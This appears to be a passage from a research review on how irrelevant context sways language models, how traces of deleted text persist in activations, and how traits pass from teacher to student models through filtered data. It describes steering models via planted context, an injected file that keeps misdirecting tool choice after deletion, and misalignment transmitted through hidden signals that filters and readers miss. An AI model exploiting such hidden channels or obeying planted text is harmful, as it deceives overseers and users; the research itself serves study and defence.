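| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers lowers the logit nearly as much as the false statement about Munich. But a lower logit does not always mean a worse answer, because subtracting the same amount from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Across the factual questions, short irrelevant openings lowered Llama-3.1-8B's logit for the right answer by 1.45 on average, but reduced that answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer by only 0.28. Wikipedia paragraphs of about 100 tokens did more harm, lowering the logit by 1.88 and the lead by 1.20. In Qwen2.5-7B, the short openings slightly helped.

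The effect begins at the irrelevant words. At "Germany", the MLP steps add information associated with Germany, and the sentence about computers barely changes this. At "Computers", they add words associated with computers, as they would in a question about computers. Some attention heads, which Kukreja and colleagues call parroting heads, then copy content from these positions to the last token, where the model predicts the answer. To confirm the copying, the researchers replaced the value a head read at one irrelevant word with another word's value, keeping the attention weights fixed. The head's output shifted towards the new word.

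Other heads, in the middle layers, attend mainly to text that could answer the question. They gave about 1 per cent of their attention to unrelated text and 19 to 27 per cent to a correct answer stated in a matching sentence. The right answer still lost support, and part of this loss appeared in a small set of mostly late heads, which the researchers call intrusion heads. When irrelevant text is present, these heads attend to it and add more support for words like "Computers". They also add less support for "Berlin", mainly because they contribute less from the question's own tokens. What they copy from the irrelevant sentence does not directly reduce support for "Berlin".

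### Testing the cause

Kukreja and colleagues used activation patching to find out which steps matter, replacing activations with those from a run without the irrelevant text. They first patched every attention head in the middle third of the layers at the last token. This restored between 41 and 90 per cent of the lost logit in four of the five models, but Qwen showed no clear recovery after long paragraphs. Stopping the same heads from attending to the irrelevant text had almost no effect. The irrelevant text had therefore probably already altered the activations of the question's own tokens, and the heads picked up its influence from those tokens.

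This replacement also removed 45 to 87 per cent of the benefit that the same four models got from a sentence stating the answer. Useful and useless context therefore seem to affect the answer largely through the same part of the model. Replacing the outputs of only the 20 top-scoring intrusion heads recovered 18 to 93 per cent of the loss in these models, while replacing those of 20 random heads recovered 5 per cent or less.

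A less demanding fix is to stop about ten intrusion heads from attending to the context. On four longer tasks, this recovered an average of 57 per cent of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text. But on factual questions, masking ten heads in this way raised Llama's logit for the right answer by less than 0.02, a tiny fraction of the drop the irrelevant text had caused. So the intrusion heads explain only part of the loss, and it is unclear why masking them helps so much more on longer tasks.

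### How much accuracy is lost

One of the longer tasks was HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two Wikipedia passages. The models received both passages and up to eight paragraphs that were not needed for the answer.

| Unneeded paragraphs | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 72% | 72% | 42% |
| 2 | 70% | 62% | 74% | 42% |
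| 4 | 44% | 40% | 50% | 32% |
| 6 | 22% | 30% | 26% | 22% |
| 8 | 18% | 24% | 22% | 18% |

Some of this loss may come from difficulty finding the right passages among similar ones. Adding a single irrelevant sentence to a school maths problem is a cleaner test. When the models reasoned step by step, one such sentence lowered Mistral's accuracy from 66 to 38 per cent and Llama's from 64 to 47 per cent. Larger models also lost accuracy in a test that scored only the first token of the answer, with Llama-3.1-70B falling from 58 to 41 per cent and Qwen2.5-72B from 90 to 84 per cent. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may lose less.

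Similar losses occur in medicine. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) added distracting statements to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Some mentioned unrelated health conditions, and others used a clinical word in a non-clinical sense, such as "stroke" in a remark about swimming. Accuracy fell by up to 17.9 per cent, and neither medical fine-tuning nor letting the model look up documents solved the problem. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* (2025) reports that typos, extra white space and colourful language in patients' messages also made a model's recommendations less accurate.

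### Bias towards a borrowed word

Irrelevant text can also favour a particular wrong answer. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 2,280 prompts covering 19 kinds of relation, such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The first sentence is true but irrelevant to the second, yet it makes "Tokyo" a stronger competitor to "Beijing". In 76 per cent of the prompts, the model preferred the right answer without the extra fact, and adding the fact cut that answer's lead over the wrong answer the fact supplied by at least 0.5. The average cut was 3.9. A smaller lead does not always produce a wrong answer, so these figures are not error rates.

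This is compatible with the rise in the logit for "Berlin" after "The capital of France is Paris". A parallel fact indicates that the question calls for a capital, which raises the logit for "Berlin", but it also introduces "Paris" as a candidate. Both logits can therefore rise while the gap between them shrinks.

When Zheng and Shi switched off 80 attention heads chosen across all the relations, the right answer regained 146 per cent of its lost lead, so the intervention did more than cancel the effect of the extra fact. Switching off heads chosen using one relation also helped with others, though less, which suggests that much of the copying mechanism is shared across relations.

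### How examples narrow the task

Examples in a prompt can also reduce the influence of irrelevant information. If a prompt reads only "Donald Trump, label:", the model might reasonably continue with "President" or "Male". A few examples that label other people by sex make the intended task clear. Learning a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning. *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the examples work partly by removing information that belongs to other possible tasks.

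The researchers first removed information with a filter that compresses the activation at the last token of a prompt without examples to a few numbers, then expands it again. They trained the filter on 2,048 prompts with known answers and left the rest of the model unchanged. In Llama 3.2-1B, whose activations are 2,048 numbers wide, a filter that kept two dimensions greatly improved accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews. However, the filter's expanding half also helps choose the words of the answer. When the researchers changed the required answers from "positive" and "negative" to "A" and "B", retraining only the expanding half gave 84 per cent accuracy, while retraining only the compressing half gave zero.

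Cho and colleagues then looked for the same process in ordinary prompts with examples, using two measures. Eccentricity is the share of the activations' total variance that lies along their main direction. Covariance flux compares the variance before and after the activations pass through the trained filter:

covariance flux = total variance of the filtered activations / total variance of the original activations

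A high covariance flux suggests that much of the variation between inputs is relevant to the task. In the later layers, covariance flux rose with the number of examples. Eccentricity also rose, but on the film reviews it fell first, apparently because the main direction initially had little to do with sentiment.

Both measures are ratios, so they can rise because task information has grown stronger, even if no other information has been removed. Cho and colleagues describe the heads responsible, which they call denoising heads, as amplifying relevant information and so reducing the relative share of the rest. The measures also cover only the last token, and the activations at earlier tokens may still hold everything the model computed there.

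With eight examples, switching these heads off lowered Llama 3.2-1B's average accuracy from 71 to 55 per cent. Switching off the same number of random heads lowered it to 67 per cent. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, the difference between switching off these heads and random ones was no more than chance could explain. The heads mattered most when none of the examples showed the correct label, so the model could not copy it. Switching them off then lowered Llama's accuracy from 15 to 1 per cent.

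The researchers also varied the labels in the examples. The table shows average accuracy over six classification tasks, counting only answers that used the expected label.

| Prompt | Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 1% | 8% |
| Instruction, no examples | 13% | 28% |
| Eight examples | 71% | 78% |
| Eight examples with random labels | 64% | 61% |
| Eight examples, none with the correct label | 15% | 22% |

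Random labels weakened the removal but did not stop it, and accuracy fell only moderately. The model therefore learns a good deal about the task from seeing which labels are possible, even when they are attached to the wrong sentences. When the correct label was missing, removal was stronger than usual. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smaller set of labels specifies a narrower task, so the model treats more information as redundant, including some it needs.

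Instructions improved accuracy but, unlike labelled examples, changed both measures only slightly. People usually give assistants instructions rather than labelled examples, so this kind of removal may be uncommon in everyday use.

Filtering also does not help with every task. No filter improved Llama's recall of capital cities, although one did help it name people's professions. Many people share a profession, so a filter can discard the person's identity and still leave the answer "nurse". The answer "Paris" identifies France, so there is nothing about the country to discard. Neither Cho and colleagues nor Kukreja and colleagues tested whether examples would protect a model against an unrelated sentence.

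### Advice after an unrelated conversation

In ordinary use, the unrelated context is often an earlier part of the same conversation. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added a new question to the end of about 34,500 real conversations between people and language models. The questions covered medical care, legal matters, government benefits, politics and what salary to ask for, with 50 on each subject. The salary questions already specified the job, the place and the person's experience. Three open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters had to answer without reasoning first.

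The average salary recommended across the 50 salary questions differed by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations. On the other subjects, where questions called for "yes" or "no", the share of a given answer differed by up to 50 percentage points. These are extremes among thousands of conversations, so typical differences were much smaller.

The users' demographics explained little of this. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. On the other subjects, at most about 2.5 answers in 50 differed. The models also inferred the users' attributes poorly. Probes could not predict these attributes well from the activations, unlike in the role-played conversations that Garg examined. When the researchers asked a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess the attributes, it did clearly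 better than always choosing the most common group for only two of them, gender and English proficiency.

The topic of the conversation mattered more. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, and conversations about budgets or job hunting led to lower ones. In one dataset, where each of 560 set opening questions counted as a topic, a statistical model with topics as its strongest predictors explained 78 per cent of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations. The other dataset had 22 broad topics, which left most of the variation in Gemma's recommendations unexplained. Its recommendations to two users differed by about $1,680 on average if they had discussed different topics and about $1,500 if they had discussed the same one.

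Topics can still produce small differences between groups. For example, younger users talked more about job hunting, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. But controlling for topic typically reduced the influence of demographics by only about 14 per cent.

A model's own earlier behaviour can also affect its later answers. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) found that on one set of risky requests, three open models refused 90 per cent of the time after refusing the previous request and 33 per cent after complying with it. However, consecutive requests were similar, so many may have deserved the same response. When the researchers held the question fixed in Llama-3.1-8B, the gap narrowed to 44 against 27 per cent. The effect largely disappeared when they shuffled the questions so that neighbouring ones were unrelated. A habit of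 refusing seems to fade when the subject changes, though the previous subject can still affect the advice a model gives.

### Effects a human reader would share

Some of the effects above might also occur in people who read the same text. A careers adviser who had just heard about someone's money worries might suggest a lower salary, and an irrelevant number in a maths problem can mislead a pupil. None of these studies tested people on the same material, so they cannot show how much of the effect is specific to language models.

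Some results are hard to explain as inferences that any reader would draw from the context. A sentence about computers would not make a person less sure that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The leakage Chen and colleagues found between sentences about two different people is as hard to explain this way. In the study by Neplenbroek and colleagues, models were more likely to tell users to see a doctor if the users had been talking about pets. After conversations about abortion, Gemma's legal advice became more favourable to the user and Qwen's less favourable. If both models were drawing such an inference, we would expect their advice to shift in the same direction.

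The replacement experiments by Kukreja and colleagues give more direct evidence that irrelevant text affects answers through the model's activations. The researchers left the text in the prompt and changed only the activations, which restored much of the support for the right answer. A supervisor reading the transcript can see the irrelevant text but cannot tell whether it changed the answer. To find out, the supervisor would have to run the question again without that text.

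### Whether an outsider could aim the effect

In Holtzman and West's experiments, observers tried to recover a secret from a model's stories. An outsider who wanted to steer a model would instead have to get text into its context, perhaps through a document or web page that the model reads, and know which way that text would push the answer.

Words copied from an earlier fact have the most predictable influence, because the writer chooses whether that fact ends in "Tokyo" or "Paris". But the fact has to resemble the question, so a careful reader is more likely to notice it. The sentence about computers is less conspicuous, but it only weakens support for "Berlin" and does not let the writer choose another capital to promote. Emotional wording may be able to set the tone of an answer. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) found that irrelevant feelings in a prompt carry over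 into a model's text, negative ones more than positive ones.

A conversation topic could shift a model's advice even if it is unrelated to the question. An outsider could test a particular model to learn which topics raise its salary recommendations, then supply text about them. Neplenbroek and colleagues did not try this, and the same topic can push two models in opposite directions, so text that works on one may fail on another. They did test a simple defence, instructing the model not to base advice on any characteristics of the user, but it helped only with the political questions.

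## How long information about earlier text persists in the activations

In most experiments with unrelated context, the question came directly after the irrelevant text. A model can misuse something it read much earlier only if the information persists in its activations. Two studies measured how long it lasts, and their findings seem to disagree. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) found that a prompt's influence on the activations fades steadily as more text follows, even though the prompt stays in the context. DeLise and Cromelin (2026) found that some models could still identify a code after its entries were no longer in the KV cache.

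### Memory in the network and a record in the text

Suppose one prompt mentions rain in Paris and another mentions snow, and a model continues each for 500 tokens. The activations at the end will differ, but perhaps only because one continuation mentions umbrellas and the other boots. Xiang therefore distinguishes information about the prompt that anyone can read in the continuation from information that may persist in the activations but is absent from the continuation.

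To measure only the memory of earlier text, Xiang followed both prompts in a pair with the same human-written passage and compared the residual streams across it. Because the passage was identical, any difference had to come from the prompts. Some pairs differed in one word, and others were paraphrases, translations or unrelated sentences. Xiang tested 100 pairs of each kind, with eight passages per pair, on models with between 160 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

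The difference shrank roughly as a power law:

difference after t tokens ∝ t^(−α)

Beyond the first few layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models. At these values, when the text after the prompt grows from 100 to 1,000 tokens, the difference falls to 20 to 28 per cent of its earlier size. At 10,000 tokens, 4 to 8 per cent of the difference at 100 tokens would remain if the law still held. However, the longest passages had only about 2,000 tokens, and in most layers of the trained Qwen models the decay slowed towards the end.

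Bigger differences between the prompts left a bigger trace in the activations but hardly affected how fast it faded. In the last layer measured in Pythia-160M, α was 0.69 when the prompts differed by one word and 0.70 when they were two unrelated sentences.

Untrained networks forgot more slowly than trained ones, with an α of about 0.2 to 0.5. In Pythia-160M, the faster forgetting appeared early in training, between 0.3 and 1 billion tokens. The deeper layers of trained Pythia models also forgot more slowly when Xiang shuffled the passage's sentences. Coherent text may displace the prompt by giving a model more relevant material to attend to, but Xiang did not test this.

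These figures slightly overstate the forgetting. Xiang averaged the difference over the eight passages before measuring its size, so traces that took a different form in each passage partly cancelled out. Without that averaging, α in the deeper layers of Pythia-160M was 0.52 to 0.57 instead of 0.58 to 0.67. So some of the information survives in a form that depends on the later text, which would make it harder for a single probe to find.

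### Direct and relayed influence

A prompt can directly influence any later token that attends to it. Attention weights always add up to one, so this direct influence fades as more tokens follow, an effect Xiang calls dilution. If a model attended equally to every token, a 30-token prompt would receive 23 per cent of the attention (30/130) after 100 further tokens, but only 3 per cent (30/1,030) after 1,000.

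The prompt can also influence a token indirectly, through intermediate tokens whose activations already carry information about the prompt. This cannot happen in the first layer, because the tokens of the shared passage start out identical after both prompts. Each later layer allows the information to pass through one more intermediate token.

Xiang proves that, for a prompt of P tokens and a model with L layers, the difference after t tokens is

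O(P(log t)^(L−1)/t)

This means that for large t, it is at most a constant times the expression in brackets. The division by t comes from dilution, and each round of relay adds at most one factor of log t.

The proof requires attention scores to stay within fixed limits, which the normalisation steps in most current transformers ensure. It also requires the activations entering those steps to stay away from zero, which Xiang checked on the texts in the study but did not prove for all texts. The theorem doesn't cover models in which each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens.

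The constant in the theorem's bound is so large that the bound is uninformative at the text lengths in the study. It becomes informative only when the text is much longer than the prompt length multiplied by the ratio of the largest to the smallest attention weight. In the early layers of trained Pythia-160M, that ratio is typically at least e^17, or about 24 million, so for a 30-token prompt the text would have to be much longer than 700 million tokens. The measured values of α are therefore not evidence for or against the theorem.

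Even where the bound is informative, it limits the prompt's influence on each token separately. Xiang notes that the theorem does not rule out small influences adding up over many successive tokens.

In untrained Pythia-160M, relay accounted for 73 to 97 per cent of the difference that remained late in the passage, excluding the first layer. After training, its share was 41 to 56 per cent. The direct and relayed parts partly cancelled each other in the trained model, so these shares only roughly measure how much each path contributes.

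Xiang gives clearer evidence about why the prompt's influence fades, using an intervention that raised the prompt's attention scores by an amount that grew with the length of the text, to offset dilution. In two deeper layers of trained Pythia-160M, α fell from 0.56 and 0.65 to 0.11 and 0.25. A boost of the same average strength to the start of the passage lowered α only to 0.34 and 0.53. So the prompt's information was still in the cache, and its influence faded largely because later tokens attended to it less. The full boost made the model worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity by 16 per cent, but half the boost raised it by only 2.6 per cent.

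Relevant instructions can fade too. Xiang told a Qwen2.5 assistant with 0.5 billion parameters to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. The output stayed entirely in French in 31 per cent of samples, and in 94 per cent with the half-strength boost. For the version with 1.5 billion parameters, the figure was 84 per cent without the boost.

### What survives when the model writes its own text

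In ordinary use, the model writes the continuation itself, so information about the prompt can also persist in the text. Xiang let two small models, Qwen and Pythia, write freely from three sets of prompts, then trained a classifier to identify the prompt using only word counts from 32 tokens of Qwen's output or 8 tokens of Pythia's.

After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. It could still identify the prompt's language 81 per cent of the time for Qwen and 84 per cent for Pythia, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. In free generation, the language lasts because each new token follows text already written in it, although between 4 and 11 of the 32 Qwen continuations in each set switched language. When both prompts had the same continuation, the trace of the language faded about as fast as that of a single changed word.

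Counting words in a short stretch of text is a crude way to detect a changed detail, so failing to detect it does not show that the text had lost all trace of it. More text might reveal more, as extra lists of numbers did for PINs.

### Retrieving a code after it has left the cache

DeLise and Cromelin limited the KV cache to the 512 most recent positions. Whenever a new token came in, the software discarded the oldest entry and left the rest unchanged. A trace of a code can outlast the code's own entry through relay, in which the model copies the trace into a later token's keys and values before the entry is discarded.

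With a window of W positions, each layer can carry information at most W − 1 positions forward. Across L layers, the maximum reach is therefore

L(W − 1)

With 32 layers and a sliding window of 512 tokens, information can travel at most 32 × 511 = 16,352 positions through the activations. Information from further back can reach the model only through later text. The practical reach may be far shorter. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that it grows only with the width of the window, not the number of layers, because information is diluted and its influence decays exponentially.

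In the first experiment, the prompt consisted of "The secret code is:", a one-token code, filler text and a question asking for the code. DeLise and Cromelin compared the model's scores for four possible codes, so guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time. A second experiment introduced the code with a longer phrase. The table gives the results by how many positions the code lay outside the last 512 tokens. The final token could still attend to a code one position outside, so only the results from two positions onward test whether information about the code persists in the activations.

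| Model | Short phrase, 2 positions outside | Longer phrase, 2 positions outside | Longer phrase, 10 positions outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32% | 30% | near chance |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47% | 35% | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 98% | 96% |

The models nearly always answered correctly when the whole prompt was available, but did no better than chance when the researchers discarded the cache and recomputed it from the last 512 tokens of text.

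The results at two positions are weaker evidence of lasting memory than they look. The question is about ten tokens long, and at a distance of two positions only its final token came too late to attend to the code. The model could have retrieved the code at the earlier question tokens and passed it on to the final one. At ten positions, nearly the whole question came too late, so the trace must have come mainly from the filler text, which the model had processed before the question appeared.

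The third experiment tested longer distances. The prompt first stated that the secret code would be the value after a certain marker. Between 32 and 1,024 tokens of filler followed, then the marker and the code, then more filler and the question. The code could be up to 256 positions outside the window, which is 767 tokens before the final token.

When the code was outside the window and fewer than 512 tokens of filler separated the explanation from the marker, Glimmer averaged 95 per cent and Mistral 54 per cent. When there were 512 tokens or more, the explanation had also left the cache by the time the code arrived. Glimmer then averaged 63 per cent and Mistral 40 per cent, while the other three models stayed close to chance. The marked code stands out from the filler, so a model might have noticed it without remembering the explanation, but the model must still have kept some information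 about the code.

Mistral and Glimmer are also the only two of the five models whose published designs include layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens. Training with such layers may teach a model to relay information, but this comparison can't establish that because the models differ in too many other ways. Choosing one of four codes takes only 2 bits, so the cache may have kept very little of the original text.

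### What remains after deletion

In these experiments, the prompt asked for the code, so the model needed to retain it for the task. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant details can also persist after the text they came from is removed. They trained models to reason in blocks and write a short summary after each one. The software then deleted the block's entries from the KV cache but kept the summary's entries, which the model had computed while it could still attend to the block.

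The researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode, unrelated to the problem or the text of the summaries, into a block of mathematical reasoning. A probe on the cache entries of the next summary, which could attend to that block, identified 65 per cent of the digits in Qwen3-8B and 71 per cent in Qwen3-32B. The summary after that never had access to the passcode, but the probe identified 27 and 23 per cent of the digits respectively, compared with 10 per cent by chance. For a summary that came before the passcode, the probe did no better than chance.

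The passcode was therefore encoded in later activations, but the probe doesn't show that the model used it. A separate test suggests that models use other information in the summaries' entries. When Kontonis and colleagues kept the wording of each summary but recomputed its entries without the deleted block, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a set of 30 competition problems fell from 66 to 51 per cent. Part of this drop may have occurred because the researchers had trained the model with the original kind of entry, so the recomputed ones were unfamiliar.

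Unwanted instructions can also keep their influence after deletion. In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 100 tasks in which it had to choose a software tool, and added a file instructing it to choose a particular wrong one. After they deleted the file's entries from the cache and adjusted the positions of the rest, the model still chose that tool in 53 cases. Leaving the file in the cache and telling the model to disregard it worked better, with the model choosing that tool in 38 cases.

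The file still had an effect after its deletion because the model had read the later text while the file was in context. Half of these prompts were longer than 10,870 tokens, so the influence could last through far more text than in the code experiments. But every later token could attend directly to the file until it was deleted, so the influence had to be relayed only once.

Fully removing the influence of deleted text requires recomputing the activations for everything that came after it. *Memory as a cache* (2026) likewise notes that hiding cache entries in place does not produce the state of a model that never read the hidden text. Recomputing only part of the later text can help. *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (2026) found that refreshing continuous stretches of tokens recovered answers that refreshing the same number of scattered tokens did not, which suggests that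 the influence of deleted text is spread over whole passages. Any remaining influence would also carry over when one model passes its cache to another.

### Why a fading prompt can still be retrieved

The two main studies are compatible because they measure different things. Xiang measured the average difference across the whole activation while the model read text unrelated to the prompt. DeLise and Cromelin asked for one particular item, and the question could draw out any remaining trace of it.

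The overall difference between two prompts' activations can shrink a lot while specific information about the earlier text stays readable. Suppose the activations at first differ equally in all 4,096 numbers, and later differ in only 41 of them, by as much as before. The overall difference has fallen to about a tenth of its original size, since √(41/4,096) ≈ 0.1. But a later layer that uses those 41 numbers can distinguish the prompts as well as it could at the start.

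If α is 0.6, about 30 per cent of the difference present after 100 tokens remains after 767 tokens, the code's greatest distance from the end of the prompt. So even by Xiang's measure, much of the prompt's influence would remain at the distances where Glimmer succeeded. The theorem doesn't rule out this result either, because it excludes models that attend only to a window.

Some of the apparent disagreement may come from the choice of models. Both studies included versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which lost information about its prompt in one study and performed close to chance in the other. Xiang did not test Mistral or Glimmer, the two models that retrieved the code best.

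Information that lasts probably has to be spread over many cache entries, because the activation at a single token seems to hold little of a long text. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoders to rebuild a text from the last layer's activation at its final token. For small Llama and Qwen models, the decoders recovered about 35 per cent of the tokens in a 16-token text but only 5 to 6 per cent in a 512-token text, though a better decoder might recover more.

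For hidden influence, whether a model can retrieve information matters more than the information's average effect on later text. A model that acts on a particular signal needs the hidden information only when the signal appears, and it can attend to the original entries directly if they are still in the cache. The concepts that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected were available in this way, although only a short exchange separated them from the question. Fading matters more for an influence that has to act continuously, as the instruction to write in French did.

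### Long sessions and larger models

None of these experiments resembles an agent working for hours. Xiang measured passages of up to about 2,000 tokens, and the longest prompts in the code experiments were about as long. The deletion experiments went up to about 32,000 tokens, but with a model of 8 billion parameters. No study used a frontier model, and the largest model tested had 32 billion parameters. Xiang measured the fading only in models that had not been trained as assistants, and notes that information might fade at a different rate in models trained on dialogue.

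In a long session, how long information persists depends largely on what the software does with old text. If it keeps all the text in the context, rerunning the same model on the full transcript would reproduce everything in the activations. If it replaces old text with a written summary and computes a new cache from that summary, only information that reached the summary survives, though perhaps only as a subtle trace in the wording. If it deletes old cache entries and keeps the later ones, the activations can hold information that appears nowhere in the remaining text. A supervisor would then need both the deleted text and the current context to work out what the model might still be using.

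The researchers also supplied the prompts and codes, so these studies don't show how long a model working on something else could retain a choice it had made itself but not written down.

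## Whether surplus information passes from one model to another

Surplus information can reach a second model when that model trains on text the first one wrote or receives the first one's activations directly. Most of the evidence concerns training, because developers routinely train new models on the output of existing ones, while most multi-model systems still pass text between models.

### Learning a preference from numbers

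In distillation, developers train a student model to imitate the output of a teacher model. They often filter that output first to keep the student from picking up anything unwanted. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that filtering can fail even when it removes every visible trace of a trait. A student can acquire a teacher's trait from training data unrelated to that trait, an effect they call subliminal learning.

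In their main experiment, the researchers told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384". They discarded every reply that broke a strict number format. They then fine-tuned another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls, and asked it questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time. Students whose teachers had no favourite gave those answers 12 per cent of the time, so training on numbers does not by itself explain the change.

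Harmful behaviour passed to students in the same way. A misaligned teacher, one that tended to give harmful answers, wrote lists of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but students trained on the rest still became misaligned. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only solutions that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. Students of the misaligned teacher again gave harmful answers, while students of aligned teachers did not. Teachers also passed on preferences through computer code.

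Cloud and colleagues looked for hints that the filters might have missed. They read many examples and asked language models to classify the data, but neither method reliably revealed the trait. Stronger evidence comes from changing the student's base model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen2.5. If the lists had contained a hint about owls that any reader could understand, both kinds of student should have learned from it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved set of weights. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, describes the condition for transfer as the teacher and student having the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

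### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. If the teacher and student start from identical weights, and the student takes one sufficiently small step towards matching any output of the teacher, that step moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or at right angles to that direction, whatever inputs the student trains on.

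A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Both weights start at 0. The model's preference for owls is a, and the number it writes is a + b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its a to 1, so it now writes 1. The student also starts with both weights at 0 and is trained to write 1. Both weights affect the number equally, so a small training step might raise each of them to 0.1. The student's preference for owls then rises to 0.1, although its training involved only a number.

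The general argument has the same form, and Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives a version of it. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a step of size ε to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by about εJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

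Δ · εJᵀJΔ = ε|JΔ|² ≥ 0

This squared length is positive unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs the student sees, in which case it is zero. The two models must start from the same weights because the argument requires J to be the same for both. In a network with different initial weights, the weight that raises the number might lower the preference for owls.

The theorem covers one small step, while real training takes many. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may not stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. Experiments with small networks suggest that the alignment can last. Cloud and colleagues trained a student only to copy teacher outputs that had no assigned meaning. The student learned to recognise handwritten digits without seeing any digits or any of the teacher's answers about them. *Sustained Gradient Alignment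 Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) repeated the experiment, and its students recognised 55 per cent of digits on average, compared with 10 per cent by guessing. In 78 per cent of training steps, the update was aligned with the direction that improves digit recognition, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075. The alignment was therefore very weak, but it lasted long enough for its effects to add up.

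Madl tested the theory more directly by training such students on 54 kinds of random noise. For each kind, Madl calculated in advance how closely the student's first step would point towards the teacher. These calculations predicted how well the student later recognised digits, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Students that started from different weights did no better than chance.

### What in the numbers carries the trait

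The theorem explains why a trait could transfer but doesn't identify what in a list of numbers carries it. Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed token entanglement as the mechanism. According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), raising a model's probability of writing "owl" also raises its probability of writing "087", and prompting a model with "087" can make it favour owls. Such links arise because a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from an activation that has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, so it can't adjust every score independently. A teacher that favours owls would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to do the same would become more likely to say "owl".

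Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect persisted when they removed the entangled tokens from the training data. They instead traced it to divergence tokens, the tokens at the few positions where teachers with different favourites would write different numbers. When they excluded these positions from the student's training, most of the transfer disappeared. This shows where the signal is in the data, but not how learning a few unusual numbers makes a student like owls.

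Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student learns a steering vector. They compared two directions in the residual stream:

teacher vector = average of (activation when told "You love cats" − activation with a neutral instruction)

student vector = average of (activation after training − activation before training)

The student vector became increasingly similar to the teacher vector as students trained on the teacher's numbers. In students that trained on ordinary numbers, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1. Removing the teacher vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, with the instruction still in place, prevented nearly all the transfer of the trait. Adding the vector to a teacher with no instruction produced numbers that passed on the trait. In trained students, undoing the change along the student vector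 removed more than half of the behaviour.

On this account, the teacher vector makes the model talk about cats, which a filter can catch, and also shifts its choice of numbers in ways that mean nothing to a reader. The student learns the same vector because it helps predict those numbers, and so picks up the liking for cats too. The trait doesn't transfer to a different model because that model represents cats by a different direction, which affects its numbers differently. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Among 16 animals, the more an animal's vector changed the original model's preferences, the better students generally learned to prefer that animal. Four of the vectors had no such effect, and students learned none of those four preferences.

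In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the student vector to the original model didn't fully reproduce the preference for cats, so the steering vector does not fully explain it. When Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, the students learned those vectors too but showed no recognisable trait.

### Whether two of the explanations are one

Madl argues that entanglement and steering are "two views of one mechanism". In Madl's experiment, a small model, Pythia-410M, learned to favour the word "seven". Madl then trained a student model to match the first model's probabilities for every word except "seven". The student's probability of writing "seven" on neutral prompts still rose from less than 0.01 per cent to about 50 per cent.

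The words whose scores rose most were close relatives of "seven", such as "eight" and "nine". A single direction in the activations accounted for 99.5 per cent of the variation in how much each word's score rose, so the student had in effect learned a steering vector. The unembedding matrix, which gives related words similar vectors, then turned this steering vector into higher scores for "seven" and its relatives. When Madl edited the output vector for "seven" to remove its overlap with the vectors of related words, the probability of "seven" fell below 0.1 per cent. Removing the output vector's overlap with random directions had no effect.

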